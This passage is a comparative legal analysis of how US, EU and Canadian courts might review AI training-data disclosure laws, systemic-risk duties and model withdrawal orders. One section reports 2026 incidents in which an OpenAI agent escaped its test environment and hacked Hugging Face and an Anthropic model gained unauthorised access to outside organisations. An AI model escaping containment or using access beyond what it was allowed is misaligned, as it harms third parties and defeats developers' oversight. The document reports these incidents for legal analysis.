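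Nine days before the hearing, the same court ruled partly for California in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a dispute over climate reports. The law firm WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the majority treated a company's report of emissions from its own operations as commercial speech and found that requiring it probably passes intermediate scrutiny. The majority rejected two milder alternatives, limiting the duty to public companies or having the state estimate the emissions itself. But it found that requiring reports on emissions elsewhere in a company's supply chain probably fails strict scrutiny, as does a separate law requiring companies to assess their climate risks.

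Training data seems closer to the first kind of report, because the developer chose, collected and used it, although other people wrote most of it. But California has weaker evidence here. In *Sanchez* the court credited studies finding that mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%, while there appears to be no comparable study of what people do with training-data summaries.

The Supreme Court could still change the rules. The drug companies that lost *Stolfi* have asked it to hear their case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, and in June 2026 it asked for the federal government's opinion. The Court does this in about a dozen of the thousands of cases it receives each term, according to *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026). The petition, which SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*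 lists as pending, challenges *Stolfi* on both speech and trade secrets. If the drug companies won, Bernal's main precedent on commercial speech would no longer stand.

### The European summary

A developer in the EU could challenge the template by invoking freedom of expression, the freedom to conduct a business and, for its trade secrets, the protection of property.

The best guide on commercial information is *Neptune Distribution* (2015). Neptune sold two French mineral waters, Saint-Yorre and Vichy Célestins, that are rich in sodium, mostly as bicarbonate. Its advertising said Saint-Yorre contained only 0.53 grams of salt per litre, less than milk. French authorities ordered it to drop such claims because EU law counts sodium from every source when a label suggests water is low in salt.

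The Court of Justice accepted that freedom of expression covers the information a business puts on labels and in advertisements. But it upheld the rule because a statement about table salt could be literally true and still mislead someone who needed to avoid sodium. The Court gave the legislature broad discretion and relied partly on the precautionary principle, since the health effects of sodium bicarbonate were uncertain.

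*Neptune* concerned a restriction on what a company could claim, whereas the AI Act compels developers to publish a summary. A developer could argue that compulsion is worse, but the Court would probably still apply similarly light review, since the summary contains facts about a product and the developer can add its own explanation. The General Court took a broadly similar approach when Amazon objected to a public archive of its advertisements.

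The developer would have a stronger argument about trade secrets, based on *ABNA* (2005). After the BSE and dioxin scandals, an EU directive required producers of animal feed to print the share of each ingredient on the label, within a margin of 15%, and to give the exact percentages to any customer who asked. The Court upheld the first duty and struck down the second. Exact figures would let customers or rivals copy a feed, and they weren't necessary to protect health, because the label already gave approximate figures and inspectors could see the producer's documents.

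The template is mostly on the safe side of this line. It uses bands instead of exact quantities and requires less detail about licensed data than about scraped data. A demand for the precise mixture of sources would be much harder to defend after *ABNA*. But trade secrecy isn't a complete defence, because the EU's trade secrets directive allows laws that require disclosure in the public interest.

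The list of domain names is the part most open to challenge. Under Recital 107 of the AI Act, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed, and a list of 200,000 websites looks fairly technical. A developer could argue that the Commission went further than the legislature had authorised. The Commission would reply that copyright holders can't enforce their rights against a company that says only that it scraped the web. It could add that the template asks for only 10% of the domains, and not for individual pages. For models already on the market in August 2025, the template also lets a provider explain why some information is missing, so the duty is less harsh on old models than California's.

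### A Canadian version

Canada has no such law, but its Supreme Court has ruled on orders to publish facts. In *Slaight Communications v. Davidson* (1989), a Toronto radio station had unjustly dismissed a salesman. An adjudicator ordered it to write him a reference that stated his sales targets and results, and to answer employers' enquiries only with that letter. The Court agreed that this limited the station's expression but upheld the order under the Oakes test. The facts in the letter were not in dispute, and the salesman needed protection from an employer that might damage his prospects.

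The Court contrasted this with a 1984 case in which a labour board tried to make a bank's president sign a letter to staff expressing views he might not hold. Canadian law therefore distinguishes facts from opinions, much as *Zauderer* does, but within the Oakes test. A judge would apply that test to a Canadian version of AB 2013 whether or not the summary counted as commercial speech.

Requiring businesses to display accurate figures can be unconstitutional if the government uses the figures for propaganda. Ontario made petrol stations display a sticker saying that the federal carbon tax cost drivers 4.4 cents a litre, rising to 11 cents, without mentioning the rebates. In *Canadian Civil Liberties Association v. Ontario* (2020), a trial judge struck down the requirement because it forced private businesses to deliver one government's political message against another. xAI accuses California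 of something similar, but a developer writes its own summary, and xAI would need better evidence of a political purpose than a trade union's slogan.

At the minimal impairment stage, the government would have to explain why the summary must cover each topic. It could probably do this for the sources of the data and the presence of personal information. The date a developer first used a dataset would be harder to explain, at least if the aim is to help consumers. Under the tobacco cases, a court might strike down an unexplained item and uphold the rest of the law.

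The developer would have little basis for a property argument, because the Canadian Charter doesn't protect property. Parliament can also exclude compensation for taking property if it does so in clear words. The developer could raise its trade secrets only when arguing that the duty burdens its expression, so secrecy counts for less in Canada than in Europe or the United States.

### Telling only the regulator

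A developer might propose a milder law under which it gives the information to a regulator in confidence. This would protect its secrets and spare it from addressing the public. Whether the alternative is as effective depends on what the information is for.

If the aim is to let consumers compare models, confidential reports can't work, because consumers never see them. A Canadian or European court would probably reject that alternative for this reason, and an American court could do so even under strict scrutiny. Confidential reports are a much stronger alternative if the aim is to keep child sexual abuse material out of training data, because an inspector can check a developer's filters without telling the public which websites the developer scraped. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites both aims in defence of AB 2013, and the second may be more compelling but fits the law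 less well.

In the EU, the alternative to publication already exists, because providers keep confidential documentation for the AI Office that covers the origin of their data. Following *WM and Sovim*, the Court would therefore ask what publication adds. The Commission could reasonably answer that it informs the owners of photographs on the internet, not all of whom the AI Office can identify.

The answer is weaker in California. According to Popular AI, an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on her drawings gets, at best, the name of a dataset and the period of collection. xAI's own summary mentions only broad groups such as public internet data. xAI can argue that such a vague document benefits nobody, but the document also reveals very little to competitors, so xAI can hardly claim as well that publishing it seriously harms its business. If California demanded more detail,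 both the benefit and the burden would grow.

### Leaving it to the developers

The other alternative is voluntary disclosure, perhaps with official encouragement. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that the burden is small because leading developers already publish "model cards", documents describing what their models do and how they tested them. A developer could cite the same practice to question whether the law is necessary.

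The state has some evidence that encouraging disclosure would not be enough, whereas it often lacks evidence about catastrophic risks. The group cites a Stanford transparency index from December 2025, which found that companies disclosed less about inputs such as data and computing power than about other subjects. xAI posted its summary two days before AB 2013 took effect. Neither fact proves that encouragement would fail, so an American court following *Playboy* might ask whether anyone had tried it. In Canada, *Irwin Toy* would let the government require summaries from every developer, including unwilling ones. The Court of Justice would probably accept the same justification under *Sky Österreich*.

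### Where the level of review decides the case

In the United States, the outcome depends mostly on whether the summary is commercial speech. If it is, California's AB 2013 will probably survive, because the state can choose from a range of reasonable measures. If it isn't, the state would have to show a compelling interest, and helping consumers choose a chatbot is unlikely to qualify. Protecting children would qualify, but the state could serve that interest by requiring developers to answer one question about illegal material instead of 12 about their training data in general.

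An American copy of the European duty might be harder to defend than AB 2013. *Stolfi* justified lighter review by the needs of people who might do business with the company, but the summary's main readers are copyright holders, who aren't the developer's customers. Congress could reply that copyright holders might do business with the developer by selling it licences, or it could add a consumer-protection aim. A change in the stated purpose could therefore change the level of review for the same list of websites.

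The level of scrutiny matters less in Europe and Canada. Even if the Court of Justice reviewed the template as closely as it reviewed the publication of farm subsidy recipients' names in *Schecke*, the Commission could show that it had considered how much detail to require about each kind of source. In Canada, a requirement to publish a factual summary is among the easier limits on expression to justify.

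Courts in all three systems would probably allow a law requiring a short factual summary that leaves out the valuable details. They would also be suspicious of a law that made xAI state whether its training data is politically biased. In *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit objected to compelled answers on a contested policy question, Canadian judges distinguish facts from opinions, and the Court of Justice would find it hard to treat such a statement like a mineral-water label. The courts are most likely to disagree about requiring developers to disclose the exact mix of their training data. An American developer could demand compensation for the disclosure and a European one could cite *ABNA*, but a Canadian developer would have to persuade a court that the requirement burdens its freedom of expression too much.

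## Assessing and reducing systemic risk under the three tests

No court has reviewed the duty in Article 55 of the AI Act to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the EU's General Court has ruled on a similar one. The Digital Services Act (2022) also makes very large online platforms assess and reduce systemic risks, though it defines the term separately. Amazon argued that this violated its rights under the EU Charter, but in *Amazon v Commission*, the General Court (2025) rejected all its arguments.

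### Amazon's challenge

A platform falls under these duties once it averages 45 million users a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the Commission designates it. Amazon had reported that its online shop exceeded that number. It challenged the threshold, arguing that it put heavy burdens on a shop that threatens neither elections nor public health.

A designated platform must assess whether its service spreads illegal content or endangers fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health or minors, and must change its design or terms if necessary. It must pay for an independent audit, open some of its data to researchers and publish a searchable archive of the advertisements it shows. It must also offer recommendations that don't depend on profiling, the automated analysis of a customer's personal data.

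The court readily found that these duties limit the freedom to conduct a business, because they might cost a company a lot, considerably affect how it organises its work or require complex technical solutions. At this stage, Amazon didn't have to prove how much the duties would cost. Adversarial testing and strong data-centre security could have the same effects, so an AI developer could expect to establish a limit just as easily.

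Amazon lost because the court found the duties justified. The duties involved political and social choices and complex assessments, so the court asked only whether they were manifestly inappropriate. It therefore held that the "mere fact" that the legislature could have chosen less restrictive measures doesn't establish a violation of Article 16.

That is hard to reconcile with Article 52(1). Read literally, the court's sentence would remove the necessity step from the review of business regulation. But the court still examined Amazon's alternatives and found that none would work as well, so the result didn't depend on the sentence.

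### The milder laws that Amazon proposed

Amazon first suggested leaving online marketplaces out of the law. The court answered that people can use a marketplace to sell dangerous products or to spread illegal content in advertisements and reviews. It pointed to Amazon's own advertising rules, whose prohibitions include political campaigning and pictures of children cycling without helmets. AI developers publish similar rules. A developer that forbids users to seek help with weapons, and tests whether its models can provide that help, would struggle to persuade this court that the risk does not exist.

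Amazon also suggested that the Commission should judge platforms individually by "qualitative" criteria, or presume that large ones pose a risk but let them prove otherwise. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria before proposing the law and rejected them as slow, expensive and uncertain. The court accepted that answer, since nobody disputed that individual assessments would take longer and use resources the Commission needed for enforcement. An American court applying strict scrutiny would be less sympathetic. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), a case about charity fundraisers, the US Supreme Court refused to let a state sacrifice speech for efficiency.

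The last alternative was to show the advertising archive only to researchers and authorities. The court thought this would be less effective, because journalists and consumer groups also use the archive to look for illegal or unsuitable advertisements.

Amazon gave the court little evidence of its costs. It didn't estimate what the changes to its computer systems would cost. It submitted an economic study to argue that rivals could copy a successful advertising strategy from the archive, but that study relied on one from 1953, and the archive doesn't show how much an advertisement increased sales. The court added that consumer protection can justify even significant costs. As in *Afton Chemical*, it didn't matter whether the Commission's impact assessment was wrong about those costs. A developer that challenged Article 55 should therefore bring its own figures, though the costs would have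 to be very large for a company with billions in revenue.

Amazon invoked freedom of expression only against the duty to offer recommendations without profiling. The court agreed that this duty limits how a platform presents its products. It upheld the duty because Amazon could keep its usual recommendations alongside the option without profiling, and because authorities have wide discretion over commercial expression. The court did not have to decide whether a duty to assess and reduce risks limits expression, so a developer whose model has to refuse certain questions could still argue that it does.

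The court was stricter about confidential information, asking whether the archive and the researchers' access were "strictly necessary". The same judgment therefore applied both a strict and a more lenient form of EU review. Amazon lost on this point too, because it suggested no alternative to researchers' access and the archive concerned only advertising, which brings in 7% of its revenue. A developer that had to show its test results to outsiders would still do better to rely on confidentiality under Article 7 than on business freedom.

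Amazon has appealed, as Tar (2026) reported in February in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*. The Court of Justice doesn't appear to have ruled by early December 2026. It can review only points of law. It could reject the General Court's sentence about less restrictive measures and still uphold the judgment, because the General Court also gave reasons for rejecting each alternative.

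### How far the ruling covers Article 55

The duties in the two laws overlap, but neither law is simply the stricter one.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 45 million users a month in the EU | 10^25 FLOP in training, or designation |
| Can the company argue that it poses no systemic risk? | No | Yes |
| Assessing risks | Yes | Yes, including adversarial testing |
| Reducing risks | Yes | Yes |
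| Outside checks | Independent audit, access for researchers | Evaluation by the Commission |
| Publication | Advertising archive, transparency reports | Nothing under Article 55 |
| Serious incidents and security | No direct equivalent | Reporting to the AI Office, protection of the model |

For most of Article 55, the developer has a weaker case than Amazon had, because it can keep its results confidential and the Act doesn't require it to hire an auditor. Differences in the threshold, the science and the aim might help the developer.

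A user count is relevant to harm on a shopping site because a dangerous toy can reach more children on a popular site. Training computation is a less direct sign of danger, but a user count would be a poor guide to the danger of a very capable model. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon may be dangerous with only a few hundred users if one of them wants to build one.

A threshold based on computation also goes out of date. Suppose better training methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. If a model at the threshold took 10^25 FLOP to train, an equally dangerous one would take only about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later. Meanwhile, more companies could afford to exceed 10^25, including some whose models were well behind the best. The threshold would then miss some dangerous models and cover more harmless ones.

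A developer would have to show that these faults make the threshold manifestly inappropriate. The AI Act already contains the flexibility that Amazon wanted, including a presumption that a provider can contest. For models below the threshold, the Act lets the Commission use qualitative criteria such as benchmark results and the quality of training data. Another criterion is reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

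This defence would weaken if the Commission rejected every provider's argument that its model was harmless, because the presumption would then work like a fixed rule. It would also weaken if the Commission never updated the number. In *Agrarproduktion Staebelow* (2006), a case about slaughtering cattle to control BSE, the Court of Justice said the institutions must amend their rules when new information changes the perception of a risk or shows that milder measures can contain it.

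Records also matter here. According to eucrim's *GC*, a case note on the Amazon judgment, the fashion retailer Zalando lost a similar case in September 2025, when the General Court let the Commission count all 83 million-plus people exposed to its platform. A developer that can't document how much computation it used, or what its model can't do, may face a similar presumption against it.

Risk was easier to establish in *Amazon* because illegal products were on sale in the company's store despite its efforts to remove them, and finding them took no scientific testing. Forecasts about AI and biological weapons are much less certain, so the EU institutions would also have to rely on precaution. But the General Court didn't require proof that Amazon had caused serious harm. When the company argued that large marketplaces check their goods effectively, the court replied that effective checks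 so far don't rule out future harm. It would probably say the same to a developer with a clean record.

The court relied heavily on the aim of consumer protection, which has its own article in the EU Charter and a line of cases allowing heavy costs to business. Article 55 also aims to protect public security and health, which are at least as important and which the Digital Services Act includes in its list of systemic risks. The connection between means and aim is less obvious for Article 55, because checking sellers removes dangerous toys from a shop, while a test that finds a dangerous ability prevents harm only if the developer acts on the result. Article 55 provides that connection by requiring developers to reduce the risks they find, which is also the part of the duty most likely to affect what a model may say.

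### A blocked duty in California

The leading American case on a duty to assess risk reached the opposite result. The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act (2022) required companies to write a report before launching any online feature that children were likely to use. The report had to consider, among other things, whether the feature could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content. The company then had to make a timed plan to reduce the risks before children got access. The state's attorney general could demand the report but had to keep it confidential, and an intentional violation could cost the company $7,500 for each affected child.

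NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against the reports. It held that California was compelling speech by making companies give their opinion on what might harm children, even if the reports stayed confidential. It added that the plans turned companies into censors for the state, since the simplest way to reduce the risk was to remove the content. The court applied strict scrutiny because the reports weren't commercial speech.

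California had a compelling interest in protecting children, but the court found the state could have used less restrictive means. The state could have given companies incentives to offer voluntary filters, taught parents and children to use them, or enforced existing criminal laws. The court listed these alternatives briefly and cited no study showing they would work as well as the reports. In Luxembourg, by contrast, Amazon argued its alternatives in detail, and the court there rejected each one.

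The decision applies more easily to some frontier-model duties than to others. The Ninth Circuit said that a duty to measure other kinds of risk and report them to the government might not be a problem. It objected to the duty before it because the risk to be assessed was that children would see speech the state disliked. Testing whether a model can break out of its test environment measures a machine's behaviour. Duties to assess the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control, two of the four risks in the European code of practice, therefore seem largely outside the ruling.

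Help with biological or chemical weapons is a harder case, because the danger comes from information the model gives its users. The state could argue that instructions tailored to a planned attack aren't protected speech and that a test score is a fact. Harmful manipulation is the closest to what California lost on. To assess it, a company has to decide when its model's persuasion becomes harmful, and reasonable people disagree about that in political advertising, religion and much else.

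An American legislature could reduce the danger by requiring companies to report measurements, such as how often a model completes a specified attack on a test network, but not their opinions of what the results mean for society. It could also require secure test environments without specifying which questions a model must refuse. A duty drafted this way would probably face intermediate scrutiny or less.

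If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, the developer would propose the same kinds of alternatives that succeeded in *Bonta*. Voluntary safeguards would be plausible, since leading companies already have them. Existing criminal law would be a weaker substitute than it was for children's websites, because the main federal hacking offences require someone to act knowingly or intentionally. If a model breaks into a network against its developer's wishes, there may be no one to prosecute.

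### The same duty under minimal impairment

If the Canadian Parliament copied Article 55, a duty to send risk assessments to a regulator would probably limit freedom of expression, because it would make a company write down its views. A duty to make a model refuse questions would probably limit it too. The government would have to justify both duties under the Oakes test. Unlike the EU institutions, it couldn't argue that the mere existence of a less restrictive measure doesn't make a duty disproportionate. It would have to explain what was wrong with each serious alternative, which it failed to do in *RJR-MacDonald*.

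Amazon's proposals show what such an explanation might involve. A developer could ask Parliament to exempt models without internet access. The government could answer that a model doesn't need the internet to explain how to make a toxin, though that answer wouldn't work for cyberattacks. The developer could also ask for an individual assessment before any duty applies. The EU's objection, that this would take longer and cost the regulator more, is less persuasive in Canada. In *Singh v. Minister of Employment and Immigration* (1985), which gave refugee claimants a right to an oral hearing, three justices doubted that administrative savings could justify limiting a right. A Canadian government should therefore emphasise the danger of leaving models untested while officials decide whom to assess.

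Canadian courts have accepted safety rules that make some people worse off. In *R. v. Michaud* (2015), the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld a requirement that large trucks carry devices limiting their speed to 105 km/h. The court accepted that drivers occasionally need to accelerate out of danger, so the device could make some journeys less safe. It still deferred to the province's judgment that slower trucks would make the roads safer overall.

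A model that refuses dangerous questions creates a similar problem, because it will sometimes refuse a legitimate one. After *Michaud*, a few mistaken refusals wouldn't make the duty unconstitutional. But the trucking rule specified a speed, so a court could see exactly what the province had chosen, whereas Article 55 has no express safeguard for lawful uses. The government's statute would be easier to defend if it added one, for example by requiring developers to give verified researchers broader access where they reasonably can.

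### The agents that broke out

Incidents in 2026 made the argument about risk less hypothetical. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

A government in any of the three systems could cite these incidents as evidence that developers can lose control of a model during testing. The incidents are weaker evidence about biological weapons, and they didn't involve mass casualties. Developers could also argue that a legal duty to test for dangerous abilities may create more occasions for accidents, since the Hugging Face incident happened during an internal cybersecurity evaluation (Herbosch 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). The obvious response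 is to require secure testing, and the Commission has asked companies whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of. But Article 55 refers to protecting the model and its infrastructure, which fits preventing theft by outsiders better than preventing a model's escape.

The inquiries also provide evidence about voluntary disclosure, the milder alternative developers are most likely to propose. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions on Article 55 (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI had already told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Both companies had also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient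 and sent formal requests, as Constantin reports from Euronews. This supports a legal duty to answer, but it is weaker evidence for a duty to test, since the companies had been testing when the incidents happened.

In November the Commission wanted more details, including how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories want the Commission to use its full powers, up to removing models from the market, and complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. That complaint would help the Commission in court, because it suggests that the legislature chose a fairly mild form of supervision.

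### Does the Act cover a model under test?

A court would first have to decide whether the Act applied. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, sets out the argument for the companies: the duties in Chapter V apply only once a company places a model on the market, and the models that escaped were still in internal testing.

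Others read the Act more broadly. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases. OpenAI's own report found that an internal-only research model had "the broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch considers that incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, has called the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

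The wording of Article 55 gives the Commission some support, because it requires providers to assess risks that stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. That requirement would make little sense if the Act ignored everything before release. The Commission's position is strongest when the escaped model is an early version of one the company sells, or when the company already uses the model in its ordinary work, and weakest when the model is an experimental one the company never intended to use outside research.

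This dispute affects proportionality because a broad reading of the Act makes the duty more effective but also more burdensome. The duty would reach into laboratories, and Article 13 of the EU Charter separately protects the freedom of scientific research. If the Commission fines a company under a reading the company couldn't have foreseen, the fine may also fail, however important its aim. The Court of Justice has long required penalties to have a clear and unambiguous legal basis, and the first company fined could argue that its penalty lacked one because even specialists disagree about whether the Act applied.

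A legislature could avoid the problem by mentioning internal use explicitly. Huxiu notes that American states have moved in this direction. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, counts later rounds of training towards its computation threshold, and an Illinois law lists development among the activities it regulates. But both laws' main disclosure duties still begin when a company deploys a model.

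### Taking a model off the market

Article 93 of the AI Act contains the most severe measure, which lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although this is formally a request, a provider that refuses faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act, so the EU courts would probably treat it as a decision the provider can challenge.

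The Commission can take several milder steps first. It can demand documents and information under Article 91. If these aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary. The AI Office can then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

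The Act doesn't require the Commission to follow this order, and Article 93 lets it act "where necessary and appropriate". Before the Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk, an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the Act sets no such condition for withdrawing a model. A court would probably read one in, because it would be strange to require less evidence for removing a model than for having it repaired. Proportionality also applies to the choice of measure. If a model misbehaves only when it can use the internet, cutting off that access for a month would be easier to defend than a recall.

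A withdrawal order would probably get closer review than the Act itself. In *Amazon*, the legislature made general choices for a whole industry, and an error in the impact assessment didn't invalidate them. When the Commission acts against one company, it has to hear the company, give reasons and produce evidence about that company's product. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Commission had blocked a merger because it expected Tetra Laval, the dominant maker of drinks cartons, to use its position to take over the market for plastic-bottle machines. The Court of Justice held that the evidence for such a prediction must be accurate, reliable, consistent and capable of supporting the Commission's conclusions. It also found that the Commission should have considered the company's promises about its future conduct. A developer that had offered to fix its model before the Commission ordered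 its withdrawal would rely on both points.

A withdrawal order is also a greater burden because it stops the business in that model altogether, whereas the court in *Amazon* noted that the duties left the company free to run its shop. Suing doesn't suspend the order, so the developer would have to ask for interim relief. When Amazon did so, a judge suspended its duty to provide an advertising archive in September 2023, but the vice-president of the Court of Justice lifted the suspension six months later because the public interest outweighed the company's financial one. That reasoning would apply more strongly if the order concerned a dangerous model.

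The 2026 incidents illustrate a further limit, since withdrawing a model from the market achieves nothing if the model that escaped was never offered there. To restrict a product the company does sell, the Commission would need evidence that the product has the same fault.

#### Prior restraint in the United States

An American developer would call a withdrawal order a prior restraint, an official order that forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume prior restraints are unconstitutional. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would damage national security.

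The government's best precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal trial judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works because he thought that wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear war. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper had published similar information, so no higher court approved the order. The precedent would help the government if a model could explain how to build a weapon of mass destruction and the explanation wasn't already available elsewhere. But withdrawing the model would also block its output on every other subject, whereas the judge in *Progressive* stopped one article.

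Procedure could matter as much as evidence. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that a censor must either approve a film or go to court promptly, and must bear the burden of proof there. The Commission can withdraw a model on its own authority and leave the developer to sue. An American agency with that power would be vulnerable to a challenge under *Freedman* if the court treated the model's output as protected speech.

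The order might escape these rules if it had nothing to do with speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop for a year because customers were using it for prostitution. The closure stopped the sale of books, but the state was responding to conduct unrelated to the books. An order to shut down an agent that keeps breaking into other companies' computers looks much like the order in *Arcara*. The comparison is weaker if officials object to what the model tells people, or if a developer wants to publish its model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit treated an export licence for encryption source code as a prior restraint, though the court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing.

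#### Total bans in Canada

Canadian courts have no separate presumption against prior restraints and would ask the usual questions about justification, but they are suspicious of complete bans. In *Ramsden v. Peterborough* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a city's ban on posters on all public property. The city had charged a musician under the ban for advertising his band on utility poles. It wanted to prevent litter and danger to traffic, but it could have limited the posters' size, number or location, or charged for cleaning up. A law banning all models above a certain size would be vulnerable for the same reason unless the government could show why restricting particular uses wouldn't be enough.

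The ban in *Dagenais v. Canadian Broadcasting Corporation* (1994) is closer to an order against one product. A judge had prohibited the broadcast of a television drama about abuse in a Catholic orphanage until several men accused of similar crimes had been tried. The Supreme Court lifted the ban. It held that a judge may order a ban only if it is needed to prevent a real and substantial risk to a fair trial, no reasonable alternative would do, and its benefits outweigh its harm to expression. Here the trial judges could have moved the trials or given the jurors clear instructions.

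If a regulator rather than a judge ordered the withdrawal, a Canadian court would ask whether the decision balanced expression and safety reasonably, and it might show more deference than in *Dagenais*. But a regulator that had never considered disabling the dangerous function, or limiting the model to supervised customers, would have trouble showing that it had balanced the two.
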